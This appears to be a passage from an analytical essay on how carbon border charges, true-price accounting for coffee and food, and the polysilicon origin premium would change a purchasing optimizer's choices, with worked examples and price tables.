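OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote* lists the defaults that member states approved in December 2025. The values here are for hot-rolled coil, an ordinary sheet steel, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne of steel. The charge uses the second-quarter price and the blast-furnace benchmark of 1.37, which applies to all three countries.

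| Country | Default before mark-up | With 10% mark-up | Charge per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 4.28 | 4.71 | €254 |
| Türkiye | 2.43 | 2.67 | €100 |
| Japan | 2.10 | 2.31 | €73 |

These charges are large enough to change what a buyer orders. According to OPIS, an Italian buyer agreed in December 2025 to take a shipload of Indian coil at around €430 per tonne. With the default charge it would cost €684, so Japanese coil would be the better buy at any price below about €610. Indonesia's default is 9.05, which gives a charge of €581. Eurometal's *EU Commission finalizes CBAM benchmarks, default values ahead of January 2026 launch* (2025) reports a sale of Indonesian coil at €490, so the charge would exceed the price of the steel. One buyer said the final price of Indian coil no longer looked as attractive.

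An optimizer given these adjusted prices will select less steel made with a lot of coal if the defaults are roughly right. It will not avoid steel that is cheap because a mill pollutes a river or underpays its workers, unless the mill happens to be in a country with high defaults.

### A published ranking of countries

The charge contains a great deal of information about how a mill makes its steel, while the market price of €430 contains little. An optimizer that receives the charge as a separate item can divide €253.86 by the certificate price, add back the free allowance of 1.34 tonnes, and recover India's default of 4.71. Deleting the country's name doesn't hide the steel's origin, since the optimizer can look up which country has that default.

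The gradual phase-in doesn't weaken this signal. If two countries have the same benchmark, the free allowance cancels when one subtracts their charges, leaving

P·(1 + m)·(d₁ − d₂)

where m is the mark-up and d₁ and d₂ are the two defaults before mark-up. Indian coil thus carries €181 more than Japanese coil in 2026. At the same certificate price the difference will be €213 in 2028, because the mark-up enlarges every difference between countries along with the charges themselves.

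Sometimes the ranking by charge differs from the ranking by emissions. Thai coil has a lower default than Japanese coil, 2.11 after mark-up, but its charge of €154 is more than twice Japan's. The benchmarks in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) depend on the production route rather than the country of origin, but the default tables assign a route to each country. OPIS lists Thailand under scrap melted in electric furnaces, whose benchmark is only 0.072. Thai mills therefore get almost no free allowance, but their default is far above what scrap-based steel usually emits. At equal market prices, an optimizer would select Turkish coil over Thai coil, although the Turkish coil causes more emissions by the Commission's figures.

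The ranking is a less clear guide to enforcement. A high default can mean that a country has old, coal-hungry mills, which may be legal there, or that the Commission lacked good data. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025) reproduces the reasons for the rules. If the Commission has no trustworthy data for a product, it is supposed to use the average of the ten most emission-intensive exporters that do have such data. Poor monitoring may well accompany weak environmental inspection, but a country can also lack a usable figure because it hardly makes the product.

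Two revisions show how much the defaults depend on the Commission's files. Between drafts in late 2025, the default for Chinese steel slab rose from 1.75 to 3.167, although Chinese mills' emissions had not risen by 80%. Fastmarkets, quoted by Eurometal, expected the increase to bring the charge to about €144 per tonne. In July 2026, the Commission corrected a series of copying errors, listed in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740* (2026). Commission staff had left out values for certain products from Albania, Gabon, Zimbabwe and other countries, so importers had to use the "other countries" figure, which was equal or higher. A system that treated high defaults as evidence of weak law would have based its view of Zimbabwe's law partly on a clerical error.

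A single worldwide default for each product would remove the ranking. It would also charge Indian and Japanese coil the same amount, so the optimizer would again choose whichever had the lower market price. The Dutch generic figure works the same way for road markings.

### Who reports measured emissions

Importers can avoid the default by declaring a plant's actual emissions. The plant must measure them by the EU's method, trace the emissions of inputs such as steel slab, and have an EU-accredited verifier check the result. According to OPIS, verification of 2026 emissions starts in 2027 because the figures must cover the whole calendar year. The first declarations are due on 30 September 2027. A buyer who orders coil in the summer of 2026 may therefore not know which of two very different charges will apply. While the default values were still in draft, importers quoted in Eurometal's *CBAM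 default-value cost seen nearing €300/t, importers warn* put the charge at nearly €300 per tonne with defaults, and at €30 to €60 for coil from cleaner Asian mills with measured data.

Riddell and Bonnet calculate the charge on coated steel from Vietnam in three cases, using the first-quarter certificate price. With the default and the blast-furnace benchmark, the charge is €87 per tonne. A plant that melts iron reduced with gas usually emits less, but it has the same default and a lower benchmark, so the charge on its steel is €155. A plant that melts scrap and has verified data pays for only 0.62 tonnes of emissions, less a small free allowance, so its charge is €39. The Climate Leadership Council's *Getting CBAM's Emissions Measurement and Verification Right* argues that the choice between these routes penalizes cleaner producers. The Vietnamese figures support this for plants that can't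 get verified, but show the opposite for those that can.

Default values also remove the financial reward for cutting emissions. An Indian mill that cuts its emissions by half a tonne per tonne of steel saves its EU customers €37.64 if they declare measured values, but nothing if they use the default. An optimizer that compares two Indian mills using the default will therefore choose the cheaper one, whatever their emissions.

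Plants that gain from measuring will tend to measure, and this changes what a default says about the others. Suppose a country has five equally large mills that emit 1.8, 2.2, 2.6, 3.0 and 3.4 tonnes per tonne of steel. The average is 2.6, so the default with a 10% mark-up is 2.86. Verification costs €15 per tonne of steel, about as much as certificates for 0.2 tonnes of emissions. Ignoring differences in benchmarks, a mill with emissions x gains from reporting if

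75.28 × (2.86 − x) > 15,

that is, if x is below about 2.66. The three cleanest mills report. The other two use the default, and they emit 3.2 tonnes on average. Before anyone chose, the best guess for an unknown mill was 2.6. Once a buyer knows that a mill uses the default, the best guess is 3.2.

The two remaining mills now pay for an average of 0.34 tonnes less than they emit, although the EU's stated aim is that defaults should not understate emissions. A 30% mark-up raises the default to 3.38, and the mill at 3.0 starts to report as well. This leaves only the dirtiest mill, which pays for almost everything it emits. The mark-up drives cleaner mills out of the default group, which makes the charge more accurate and makes use of the default a clearer sign of a dirty mill. The Commission could achieve the same effect by recalculating the default from the mills that still used it, as their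 average of 3.2 plus 10%.

In practice, a mill's use of the default is still only weak evidence that it is dirty, because many clean mills may fail to get verified. Some European traders told OPIS that up to 80% of imported emissions could end up on defaults. Suppose half of a country's mills are clean, only clean mills ever report, and 80% of all mills use the default. Then 62.5% of the default users are dirty, not much more than the 50% among all mills. If verification becomes easy and only 55% of mills still use the default, 91% of them are dirty. In a few years, the same list of charges will therefore be a better guide to which mills are dirty, even if no mill changes how it makes steel.

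A mill's use of the default may also be a clue to how well its government enforces the law. A mill that refuses to let a foreign verifier in could be hiding an illegal waste pit as well as its carbon emissions. But it could instead be obeying a law that its government does enforce. A Chinese consultant told OPIS that companies could break China's strict security rules by giving foreign verifiers unrestricted access.

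### Gaming the data

A company with one clean mill and one dirty mill can sell the clean steel to the EU, declare measured emissions, and sell the dirty steel elsewhere. This practice, called resource shuffling, lowers the charge and the emissions that the EU buyer's optimizer counts, but it doesn't change total emissions. Sandbag (2024), a climate think tank, saw the CBAM's reliance on measured emissions as an incentive for resource shuffling and proposed default values as the remedy. A default value removes the gain from shuffling between two mills in the same country, but it also stops rewarding the cleaner mill.

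Country defaults allow another kind of arbitrage. Suppose a trader ships Indian slab to Türkiye, a mill there rolls it into coil, and the rolling makes the coil Turkish for customs purposes. On default values, the charge falls from €254 to €100. If the detour costs less than €153 per tonne, a supply-chain optimizer will choose it, and the lower charge will have caused extra shipping. EY (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Commission proposed measures against misdeclared emissions and supply chains that companies redesign artificially to get lower defaults.

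The existing rules block one way of hiding an origin. Importers can combine measured data for a plant with defaults for its inputs, so an importer might claim not to know where a plant's slab came from to avoid a high country default. For an input of unknown origin, the Commission therefore applies the default of the country with the highest emissions for that input, plus the mark-up. Deleting a source label, which made the enforcement gap harder to find in the worked example, would bring the highest default charge for that input under this rule.

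## True prices for food

The food trade has produced a broader adjusted price than the Dutch environmental indicator, which leaves out working conditions, or the EU's border charge, which covers only carbon. This price also includes charges for child labour and poverty incomes. True Price, a Dutch social enterprise, estimates the monetary cost of a product's harm to people and nature and adds it to the market price. True Price's *Monetisation Factors for True Pricing* (2021) states that the aim is to let consumers see the resulting price and pay it voluntarily.

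### From a market price to a true price

True Price divides an assessment into five steps. The assessor sets the goal and audience, looks for the parts of the supply chain where the worst harm is likely, and collects data on them. She then multiplies each measured harm by a monetisation factor, a sum of money per unit of harm, and finally interprets and reports the results. The calculation is

true price = market price + Σᵢ fᵢ·qᵢ

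where qᵢ is how much of harm i one unit of the product causes, and fᵢ is the factor for that harm. True Price calls the sum the true price gap.

This example uses a kilogram of roasted coffee that sells for €12.00. The child labour factors below are from *Calculating Externalities*, for version 4.0.2 of the method, and the carbon factor is from *Data Sources for True Cost Accounting*. The market price and the quantities are invented. The last row assumes that the remedy for a low income is to pay the farmer the shortfall.

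| Harm | Quantity per kg | Money factor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 5 kg | €0.312 per kg | €1.56 |
| Hazardous child labour | 3 minutes | €42.00 per hour | €2.10 |
| Other child labour | 6 minutes | €15.30 per hour | €1.53 |
| Farmer's shortfall from a living income | €1.00 | €1 per euro | €1.00 |

The gap is €6.19, so the true price is €18.19. A full assessment would add land use, water, pollution and underpaid employees.

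Albert Heijn, a Dutch supermarket chain, tested true pricing on coffee in April 2023. In three small shops, customers saw two prices for each cup and could choose the higher one. True Price's *True pricing experiment bij Albert Heijn* (2023) puts the gap at €3.33 per kilogram for Brazilian coffee and between €16 and €17 for Ethiopian coffee. The shops' blend was 85% Brazilian, which gives a gap of about €5.30 per kilogram.

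The most expensive cup for society was the *koffie verkeerd*, a coffee with plenty of milk. Its 12 grams of coffee add about 6 cents, and its 22 centilitres of cow's milk, at €1.32 per litre, add about 30 cents, for a total of 36 cents. Oat milk lowers the total to 11 cents. These figures are rough. The estimate for a black coffee is 8 cents, with a 75% uncertainty range of 4 to 18 cents.

### Why a breach of rights costs what it takes to repair

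True Price's *Remediation guidelines for true pricing* (2025) treats external costs as breaches of social and environmental rights, which someone has to remedy and prevent. This rights-based method follows the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and sets the money factor for a breach at the cost of remedying it. Remedy can mean restoring what people lost, compensating them, preventing a repetition, and in some cases paying a penalty. The factor of €42 for an hour of hazardous child labour combines compensation, prevention and a penalty.

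A welfare-based method could give a very different figure for the same hour. If a family needs the child's wage badly enough, an economist might find that the family gains more than the child loses and put the net damage at zero. Under the rights-based method, the company still owes the child a remedy.

True Price's *Child Labour* acknowledges that no sum of money can capture the harm. GAIN, the Global Alliance for Improved Nutrition, sees an ethical problem in putting such costs into prices, because this risks turning human rights into commodities. The problem is worse with an optimizer than with a shopper, who knows that €42 isn't a fee for hiring a child. The optimizer will choose a plan that uses an hour of hazardous child labour if it saves €43 elsewhere. A buyer who considers child labour unacceptable at any price should add a constraint that sets the hours to zero, but this requires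 knowing which farms employ children.

### Hidden costs measured as lost welfare

*True Cost Accounting (TCA) as a transformative approach for livestock agri-food systems* (Baltussen, Bonnet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes remedy from two other ways to value a harm in money. Damage costs are the losses of the people affected. Abatement costs are the costs of meeting a target such as an emissions cap, and Britain's carbon value is one example.

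The best-known estimates of the damage done by the world's food come from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which devoted its 2023 and 2024 annual reports to the subject. Its total is often quoted as about $12 trillion a year, though Baltussen and colleagues cite about $10 trillion from the 2023 report, and GAIN now puts it at more than $11 trillion. By GAIN's account, diet-related illness makes up $8.1 to $9.8 trillion, much of it in lost productivity. GAIN's *Quantifying the Environmental Impacts of Food* (2025) gives the FAO's environmental total as $2.95 trillion, covering climate change, water scarcity, land-use change and surplus nitrogen. Even with the lower health figure, the two add up to $11.05 trillion, so poverty and labour abuse can account for only a small part of the total.

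If a buyer used these figures to adjust prices, most of the adjustment would depend on what people eat rather than how it was produced. The health charge would be the same for sugar from a plantation with forced labour as for any other sugar, because both cause as much diabetes. Like the flat surcharge in the worked example, it would push a menu away from sugar without changing which plantation is cheapest. The Albert Heijn calculation, by contrast, includes child labour and leaves out consumers' health.

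Valuing damage by lost productivity also makes harm to poor people look small. An injury that keeps a picker in Ethiopia at home for a month costs far less in lost output than the same injury to a German engineer. A charge based on lost productivity would be lowest in many of the places where employers can most easily ignore safety rules.

### A week of true prices at Penny

From 31 July to 5 August 2023 the German discount supermarket Penny charged what it called the true price for nine products in all its stores, about 2,150 of them. Scientists at the Nuremberg Institute of Technology and the University of Greifswald had calculated the surcharges from effects on soil, climate, water and health. They did not include labour. These are the prices in Nuremberg Institute of Technology's *A HoMaBiLe project in friendly collaboration with the Ohm*, with the surcharge also worked out by weight:

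| Product | Normal price | Campaign price | Surcharge | Surcharge per 100 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic fruit yogurt, 400 g | €1.19 | €1.56 | 31% | €0.09 |
| Fruit yogurt, 450 g | €1.19 | €1.64 | 38% | €0.10 |
| Organic sliced cheese, about 190 g | €2.19 | €3.70 | 69% | €0.79 |
| Maasdamer cheese, 300 g | €2.49 | €4.84 | 95% | €0.78 |
| Organic mozzarella, 200 g | €1.29 | €1.92 | 49% | €0.32 |
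| Mozzarella, 200 g | €0.89 | €1.55 | 74% | €0.33 |
| Organic sausages, about 190 g | €3.29 | €5.36 | 63% | €1.09 |
| Wiener sausages, 400 g | €3.19 | €6.01 | 88% | €0.71 |
| Vegan schnitzel, 200 g | €2.69 | €2.83 | 5% | €0.07 |

The institute concluded that organic food causes lower environmental costs than conventional food. That holds for the percentages, partly because organic food is more expensive to begin with, but by weight the two kinds of cheese are about equal and the organic sausages are worse. (The packs contain different sausages, so the comparison is rough.)

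Sales of eight of the nine products fell, and only vegan schnitzel sold more. Neerman (2024), in *What can we learn from Penny's "True pricing" experiment?*, reports that sales fell 43% for ordinary mozzarella and 29% for organic. Robertz and Krämer, in *PENNY project "True costs 2023" analysed*, report that sales of organic products consistently fell less. For mozzarella, at least, the smaller surcharge on the organic version is enough to explain the difference, because each 1% added to the price reduced sales by about the same proportion, 0.58% for ordinary and 0.59% for organic.

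Every Penny store took part, so the researchers had to compare sales with other periods instead of with stores charging normal prices in the same week. In *Optimal Green Retailing*, Semken, Allcott and colleagues (2024) found that sales responded to the surcharge only half as strongly as they normally do to short-term price cuts. They suggest that shoppers liked giving to a good cause, because Penny donated the extra revenue of €325,000, plus €50,000 of its own, to a project that helps Alpine dairy farmers save energy. The trial therefore probably understates how far sales would fall if the grocer or the government kept the money. The researchers judged that the campaign increased overall welfare, though two of the scientists who calculated the surcharges also worked on this evaluation.

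The effect on attitudes was less encouraging. The researchers surveyed 2,255 people in total before and after the campaign. Afterwards, 53% said the campaign had made them more aware of true costs, but 46% called it greenwashing. According to Zukunft des Einkaufens' *Kampagne „Wahre Preise“ bei Penny*, support for printing true costs on products fell by 19%, for a surcharge by 27%, and for a tax by 22%. Robertz and Krämer suggest that high prices everywhere had made customers sensitive.

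People also learned little about individual products. Their estimates of a product's true cost rose whether they had underestimated or overestimated it before. Semken and colleagues found no substantial change in beliefs about the size of the damage.

An optimizer needs no persuasion and has no buying habits, whereas 93% of the customers who bought the products at the higher price said that they always bought them. But the surcharges would not always change the optimizer's choice. Ordinary mozzarella is 40 cents cheaper than organic at normal prices and 37 cents cheaper at true prices, so a program that buys for a canteen would still order the ordinary cheese. It would, however, replace Wiener sausages with vegan schnitzel if the recipe allowed it, because the price of 200 grams rises from €1.60 to about €3.00 for the sausages and only from €2.69 to €2.83 for the schnitzel. As with a carbon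 price on power plants, the adjustment affects the choice between products more than the choice between producers of the same product.

### How far the methods disagree

*Quantifying the Environmental Impacts of Food*, by GAIN and partners including True Price, reviews 85 publications from 2018 to April 2025 on the environmental costs of food. About three quarters concern rich and upper-middle-income countries. Low-income countries appear only in global assessments, and Africa accounts for 5% of the studies. Only a tenth of the publications cover the whole chain from farm inputs to waste, and a quarter use primary data. Of the 74 studies of particular foods or food groups, four include coffee, cocoa or tea.

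The data are thinnest for many of the places where enforcement gaps are likely to be largest. Assessors replace missing data with averages and data from elsewhere, much as the Dutch database does for asphalt. Even for Germany, True Price had no suitable farm data, so it used data from Canadian cows to estimate the environmental impact of Albert Heijn's German milk. If a German dairy illegally dumps its slurry in a stream, the milk's true price will not include the damage.

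The review counted 13 ways of putting a monetary value on harm. Many studies combined several, and none explained its choice. Some authors also equated the cost of reducing existing pollution with the cost of preventing it, but the two would be equal only in an ideal market.

The result depends heavily on which set of prices is used, even within the Netherlands. True Price's carbon factor is €312 per tonne, compared with €50 in the older Dutch weights for roads and bridges. The 5 kilograms in the coffee example would therefore cost €1.56 with True Price's factor and €0.25 with the older one.

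Totals for real coffee are harder to compare. Oiconomy Pricing's *Real price of coffee* (2023), which uses the cost of preventing harm, found €6.09 of hidden costs in a kilogram that sold for €13.70. This is close to the €5.30 for Albert Heijn's blend, but that may be a coincidence because the beans came through a different supply chain. Oiconomy Pricing's *Moyee Coffee* also reports €3.14 of benefits to outsiders from the same coffee. Subtracting them would reduce the adjustment to €2.95. A rights-based method has good reason not to subtract them, because planting a tree on one farm does not remedy child labor on another.

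Studies that use the same method can produce very different results. True Price's *Bocca Coffee* gives a gap of €0.975 per kilogram for a Brazilian specialty coffee, less than a third of the €3.33 for Albert Heijn's Brazilian beans. The Bocca study used data from the farm and covered six impacts, while the Albert Heijn study covered nine, including child labour and air pollution. Some of the difference may be due to better farming, but an optimizer that received both figures would count all of it in favour of Bocca's supplier.

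### Three different sums for the same hour

True prices can correct an optimizer's choice between products. In a 2013 case study of coffee from Brazil, True Price found that Fairtrade Organic coffee had the higher market price but the lower true price. An optimizer minimizing price would have switched to the Fairtrade Organic coffee if given true prices instead of market prices.

Whether they also remove the signal depends on which sum the assessor adds. Oiconomy Pricing values child labour at what it would cost to replace the children with fairly paid adults, which is close to an avoided compliance cost. Suppose that two farms sell the same coffee and that each kilogram requires three minutes of dangerous work. Farm P employs adults at €2 an hour. Farm Q illegally employs children at €1 an hour. All other costs come to €8.00, so P charges €8.10 and Q charges €8.05. Suppose also that economists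 put the damage to the children at €0.50 per kilogram. (Apart from the €42 factor, all these figures are invented.)

| Added to Q's price | Amount | Q's adjusted price | Q minus P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €0.00 | €8.05 | −€0.05 |
| Wages saved | €0.05 | €8.10 | €0.00 |
| Damage | €0.50 | €8.55 | €0.45 |
| Cost of remedy | €2.10 | €10.15 | €2.05 |

Charging for damage or remedy makes the optimizer buy from P. With the cost of remedy, the two farms' prices differ by €2.05, 41 times the market difference of five cents, which could easily be lost among differences in soil and freight. If the charge is only the wages saved, the farms' prices are equal and the optimizer can't distinguish them by the breach. Damage and avoided cost conflict in the same way in the worked example. Including a penalty in the remedy sharpens the conflict, because a penalty is meant to make the offender pay more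 than he gained.

The table assumes that the assessor knows what happens on each farm, but True Price used each country's sector average for child labour in Albert Heijn's coffee. If P and Q are in the same country, they then get the same surcharge, as with the EU's default values, and the optimizer keeps buying from Q. If they are in different countries, the surcharges differ even if neither farm employs children.

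Wageningen University & Research has developed scores that rate the risk of child labour, forced labour and other abuses for particular commodities. Vervelde, Boone and colleagues (2024) explain in *True Cost Accounting (TCA) as a tool to help businesses* that these scores help companies see where abuses are likely along the supply chain of a product from a particular region. A ranking is useful for that purpose, but if a buyer converts the risk into money, the ranking becomes part of the price.

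For example, suppose 2% of coffee workers in one country and 0.1% in another are victims of severe forced labour, and each worker produces 1,000 kilograms a year. The highest factor in version 4.0.2 is €139,000 per full-time worker. The surcharge is then €2.78 per kilogram in the first country and €0.14 in the second. A system given the factor and the yield can calculate the 2% from the surcharge, much as it could recover India's default from the border charge. A farm without forced labour in the first country also pays the €2.78, unless the buyer accepts evidence from individual farms.

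A high true price can reflect poverty as well as weak enforcement. The largest part of the Ethiopian gap, about 47% or nearly €8 per kilogram, is the shortfall between what farmers earn and a living income. True Price attributes this to small, poorly equipped farms. Ethiopia could enforce every labour law perfectly and still have farmers this poor, so a system that treated the true price as a measure of lawlessness would misjudge the country.

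The farmers might not benefit from the correction either. Ethiopian coffee would have to be about €13 per kilogram cheaper than Brazilian coffee for the optimizer to choose it at true prices. If the buyer uses the true price only as a shadow price and pays nobody the difference, the optimizer stops ordering from Ethiopia and the farmers earn less than before, even though the method starts from their right to a remedy. Albert Heijn's experiment avoided this because its customers' voluntary payments went to the Rainforest Alliance for projects in the company's coffee supply chains.

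### Making harm visible

Advocates of true prices can answer much of the criticism about uncertain figures by saying that the figures are meant to prompt action. *Child Labour* describes the aim as making social costs visible and so reinforcing the duty to prevent abuses and repair the harm. GAIN likewise wants people to see the hidden impacts of food and act on them. On this view, a figure that is wrong by half is still useful if it leads a coffee company to look for child labour on its suppliers' farms.

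Vervelde and colleagues name three uses of true-cost accounting in business: creating transparency, weighing one problem against another, and giving people an incentive to behave better. Weighing depends on transparency, because a manager can't compare child labour with water pollution without information about both. They also report the criticism that turning everything into money can hide how a result was calculated and shift responsibility from decision-makers to researchers. The remedy is to show more of the calculation, including the quantities and the factors.

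A filter for signal removal has to do the reverse and leave out the breakdown, because the optimizer can identify where children work from a separate line for child labour. The filter also has to remove differences in the total that follow the enforcement gap, which are the differences a true price exists to show. The advocates would rightly object that a price list that gives coffee picked by children the same price as other coffee conceals the abuse again, this time deliberately.

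A company could try to satisfy both sides by giving its managers the full account and the program a single reference price for coffee. The managers would choose the farms, and the program would set only the amount of coffee to use. This works if the program has no other data, but True Price publishes its results, so a program with web access can find the Ethiopian figures. Keeping those figures private would protect the filter, but it would also withhold them from the shoppers, journalists and competing buyers whom true pricing is meant to inform.

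Secrecy would also stop the company from using the program to plan farm inspections or decide where to fund schools for children who now pick coffee.

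## The price premium for polysilicon made outside China

In mid-January 2026, polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar cells and computer chips, cost about $19 a kilogram if it was made outside China and about $7 if it was made in China. Part of the difference is a due-diligence premium, which buyers pay for documented origin because American customs officers might otherwise stop their solar panels at the border. The market sets this premium, whereas in a true price for coffee an assessor decides what an hour of forced labour should cost.

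### An import law and two markets

China made 92.1% of the world's polysilicon in 2025. Producers make polysilicon from silicon metal, which smelters extract from quartz. Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, supplied 56.5% of China's silicon metal. Bernreuter (2026) writes in *US Section 232 solar import hurdles* that the Chinese solar industry depends considerably on forced labour in Xinjiang's quartz mines and smelters.

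US Congress' *Public Law 117-78* (2021), the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, is meant to keep goods made with forced labour out of the United States. Since June 2022, customs officers have had to presume that forced labour went into anything made "wholly or in part" in Xinjiang, or by a company on an official list. To overcome this presumption, according to Steptoe's *Understanding the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act and What Comes Next*, an importer must follow the government's due-diligence guidance, answer all the customs agency's questions, and show by clear and convincing evidence that nobody used forced labour. Few importers succeed, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Importers can also get detained goods released by showing that the law doesn't apply to them, for example because nothing in the goods came from Xinjiang. So a document that traces silicon to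 another region is worth more to an importer than evidence about how a smelter in Xinjiang treats its workers.

The words "in part" matter because polysilicon passes through several factories. One melts it into ingots and saws them into wafers, another turns the wafers into cells, and a third assembles the cells into solar panels, called modules. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement of Forced Labor Law Expands* explains that customs officers may detain goods from a second country if the materials have a link to Xinjiang at any level, and that polysilicon is a high-priority sector. A Vietnamese factory that sells modules to Americans therefore needs silicon with a documented history, while a factory that sells only to Chinese solar farms doesn't.

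Trade rules have split the polysilicon market before. In 2013 China imposed duties on American and South Korean polysilicon, and the price in China rose above the international price.

### The gap since 2023

When Congress passed the law in December 2021, polysilicon was expensive everywhere after a year of shortage. Chinese producers then built far more capacity than solar manufacturers needed. By March 2023, polysilicon made outside China cost 42% more than Chinese polysilicon, according to figures from the South Korean producer OCI reported in Argus Media's *Premium for non-Chinese polysilicon rises* (2023).

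For later dates, the price agency OPIS publishes weekly prices for both markets, which appear in pv magazine's *Compliance premiums lift global polysilicon prices* (2026) and similar reports. Chinese quotations include 13% value added tax (Bernreuter Research, *Polysilicon Price Trend*, 2025). The Chinese prices below exclude it, except perhaps for 2023, where it is unclear whether OCI included the tax. Each row compares prices from the same week, or the same month for 2023.

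| Date | Outside China, per kg | China, per kg | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | $34.00 | $24.00 | $10.00 |
| 2–3 December 2025 | $18.32 | $6.38 | $11.94 |
| 13 January 2026 | $18.73 | $6.78 | $11.95 |
| 10 February 2026 | $18.94 | $6.53 | $12.41 |
| 14 April 2026 | $19.14 | $4.42 | $14.72 |

The premium rose from 42% to more than 330% of the Chinese price, but in dollars it grew by less than half. Between January and April 2026 it widened by $2.77, of which $2.36 came from a fall in the Chinese price. The main change was a deeper glut in China, so using the premium to measure American customs enforcement would exaggerate any tightening that spring.

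The price outside China almost halved between March 2023 and December 2025, while the law remained in force. pv magazine's *Global polysilicon prices drop, China polysilicon prices rise* (2023) reports that the price fell 6% in a week to $28.20 in August 2023, and that traders said demand was strong and they couldn't explain the fall. pv magazine's *Polysilicon prices decline amid rising inventories, weak demand* (2024) attributes a later fall to trade barriers. The United States was then preparing antidumping duties on cells and modules from four Southeast Asian countries. Manufacturers who sell fewer panels to Americans need less documented silicon, so a stricter trade rule can lower the premium as well as raise it.

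In January 2026 some buyers paid extra for polysilicon with a secure and compliant supply chain. Traders attributed this to two risks other than the forced-labour law. One was a US investigation into polysilicon imports under Section 232, a national-security provision of trade law. The other was rules that restrict tax credits for solar projects with components from "foreign entities of concern". In February, pv magazine reported that one producer had raised its price because it expected the investigation to end well for allied countries. Buyers mostly refused to pay the higher price.

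By April, according to pv magazine, some buyers were paying significant premiums for American polysilicon. Others had reportedly arranged compliant supply chains through Africa and the Middle East that used traceable Chinese polysilicon, at much lower cost. The forced-labour law allows this if the tracing is genuine and shows that the material came from outside Xinjiang. For these buyers, the region within China mattered, so the $19 price for polysilicon made outside China overstated the cost of complying.

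In August, President Trump announced import price floors and a 15% duty on products made from polysilicon. OPIS's price for polysilicon made outside China rose less than half a percent, from $19.23 that week to $19.31 around the start of October. Traders may have anticipated the measure. They may also have had few deals to reprice, because in April the monthly spot trade outside China was only a few hundred tonnes, while Chinese plants produced 114,900 tonnes in November 2025.

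### What the gap consists of

Production costs allow a rough division of the April gap into three parts:

| Part | Per kg |
|---|---|
| Chinese producers selling below full cost | about $2 |
| Higher production cost outside China | $3.50–6.50 |
| Markup over production cost outside China | $6.10–9.10 |

The $2 is the gap between the April price of $4.42 and a Chinese break-even price of roughly CNY 50, or about $6.50 without tax. In April, large producers said that CNY 31–32 covered only their raw materials and electricity, and the market price was CNY 34. A producer with idle capacity will keep selling at that price, because the plant is already built and each kilogram still brings in slightly more than the cost of the materials and electricity used to make it. Unsold stocks also pushed the price down. China probably entered 2026 with over 500,000 tonnes of unsold polysilicon, more than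 four months' output.

The cost outside China comes from estimates for Wacker, a German producer with a plant in Tennessee. 凤凰网's *美国对进口多晶硅设每公斤21美元最低限价，瓦克CEO称帮不了本土产业* (2026) puts it at $10 to $13 per kilogram. Wacker's plants run far below capacity, which raises their fixed costs per kilogram, so a producer running closer to capacity could have lower costs. Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon News* (2026) reports that the Malaysian company OCI TerraSus plans to double its capacity by 2029, which suggests that $19 is comfortably above its costs.

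Electricity probably explains a good part of the cost difference. If a kilogram takes 60 kWh, power that is 5 cents per kWh cheaper saves $3. Some of China's cheap power is hydropower from Sichuan and Yunnan, where producers cut output in the dry season because electricity gets more expensive. But cheap coal power could reflect an enforcement gap, for example if a power station leaves its filters off. The production costs also reflect any saving from forced labour at the quartz mine or the smelter, but none of these figures isolates it.

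The markup of $6.10 to $9.10 is the best candidate for a due-diligence premium, but it can't be divided further using published prices. A buyer of Malaysian polysilicon pays a single price for protection against having shipments detained, losing a tax credit and facing future tariffs on Chinese goods. In January, traders cited Section 232 to explain a small increase in an already large premium, so their explanation doesn't show that the forced-labour law had stopped mattering.

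American trade policy also mixes these motives. The USTR's *Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force Release of the 2025 Update* (2025) describes the forced-labour ban partly as a way to protect American companies from unfair competition. In November 2026 the United States proposed tariffs against industrial overcapacity in 14 economies. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) reports that officials blamed the overcapacity partly on inadequate labour protection. Separate tariffs over forced labour were already in place.

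Some of the markup may come from ordinary market power. Documented polysilicon isn't scarce. Wacker has idle capacity, and a new 100,000-tonne-a-year plant in Oman stopped production because it found too few buyers. Competition among idle plants should pull the price down towards $13. Long-term contracts at stable prices may have prevented this, or the few sellers may prefer not to compete.

The price of traceable Chinese polysilicon, which the April report doesn't give, would help separate these causes. Its premium over ordinary Chinese polysilicon would show roughly what buyers pay for proof that their silicon doesn't come from Xinjiang, and the rest of the gap to $19 would reflect everything else.

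### A solar module at five silicon prices

The price of silicon affects how engineers design a module. During an earlier shortage, in 2005, manufacturers made wafers much thinner, and silicon use fell from 13 to 10 grams per watt. OPIS's conversion between dollars per kilogram and dollars per watt now implies about 2.1 grams per watt. At that rate, the April gap comes to 3.1 cents per watt, while a whole Chinese module cost 10.7 cents per watt in October.

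Suppose an optimizer chooses between TOPCon solar cells, now the mainstream type, and older PERC cells. Bernreuter's wafer figures imply that PERC needs 27% more silicon per watt, or about 0.56 grams more if production losses are proportional. Suppose TOPCon otherwise costs 0.5 cents more per watt to make. The optimizer can also choose a thinner wafer, which saves 0.2 grams of silicon per watt but adds 0.3 cents per watt in breakage. Both costs and the saving from thinner wafers are invented. TOPCon pays off if silicon costs more than about $8.90 per kilogram, and thinner wafers pay off above $15.

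| Silicon price given to the optimizer | Per kg | Saved by TOPCon, cents/W | Saved by thin wafers, cents/W | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese price | $4.42 | 0.25 | 0.09 | PERC, standard wafer |
| Production cost outside China | $11.50 | 0.64 | 0.23 | TOPCon, standard wafer |
| Chinese price plus markup | $12.06 | 0.68 | 0.24 | TOPCon, standard wafer |
| Chinese price plus January's gap | $16.37 | 0.92 | 0.33 | TOPCon, thin wafer |
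| Price outside China | $19.14 | 1.07 | 0.38 | TOPCon, thin wafer |

The production cost and the markup are the midpoints of their ranges. If Wacker's cost is a fair measure of what polysilicon costs without forced labour, the best design is TOPCon with standard wafers. On that assumption, using the Chinese price leads to the wrong cell type. Using the $19 price outside China leads to the wrong wafer thickness, because that price covers far more than resources.

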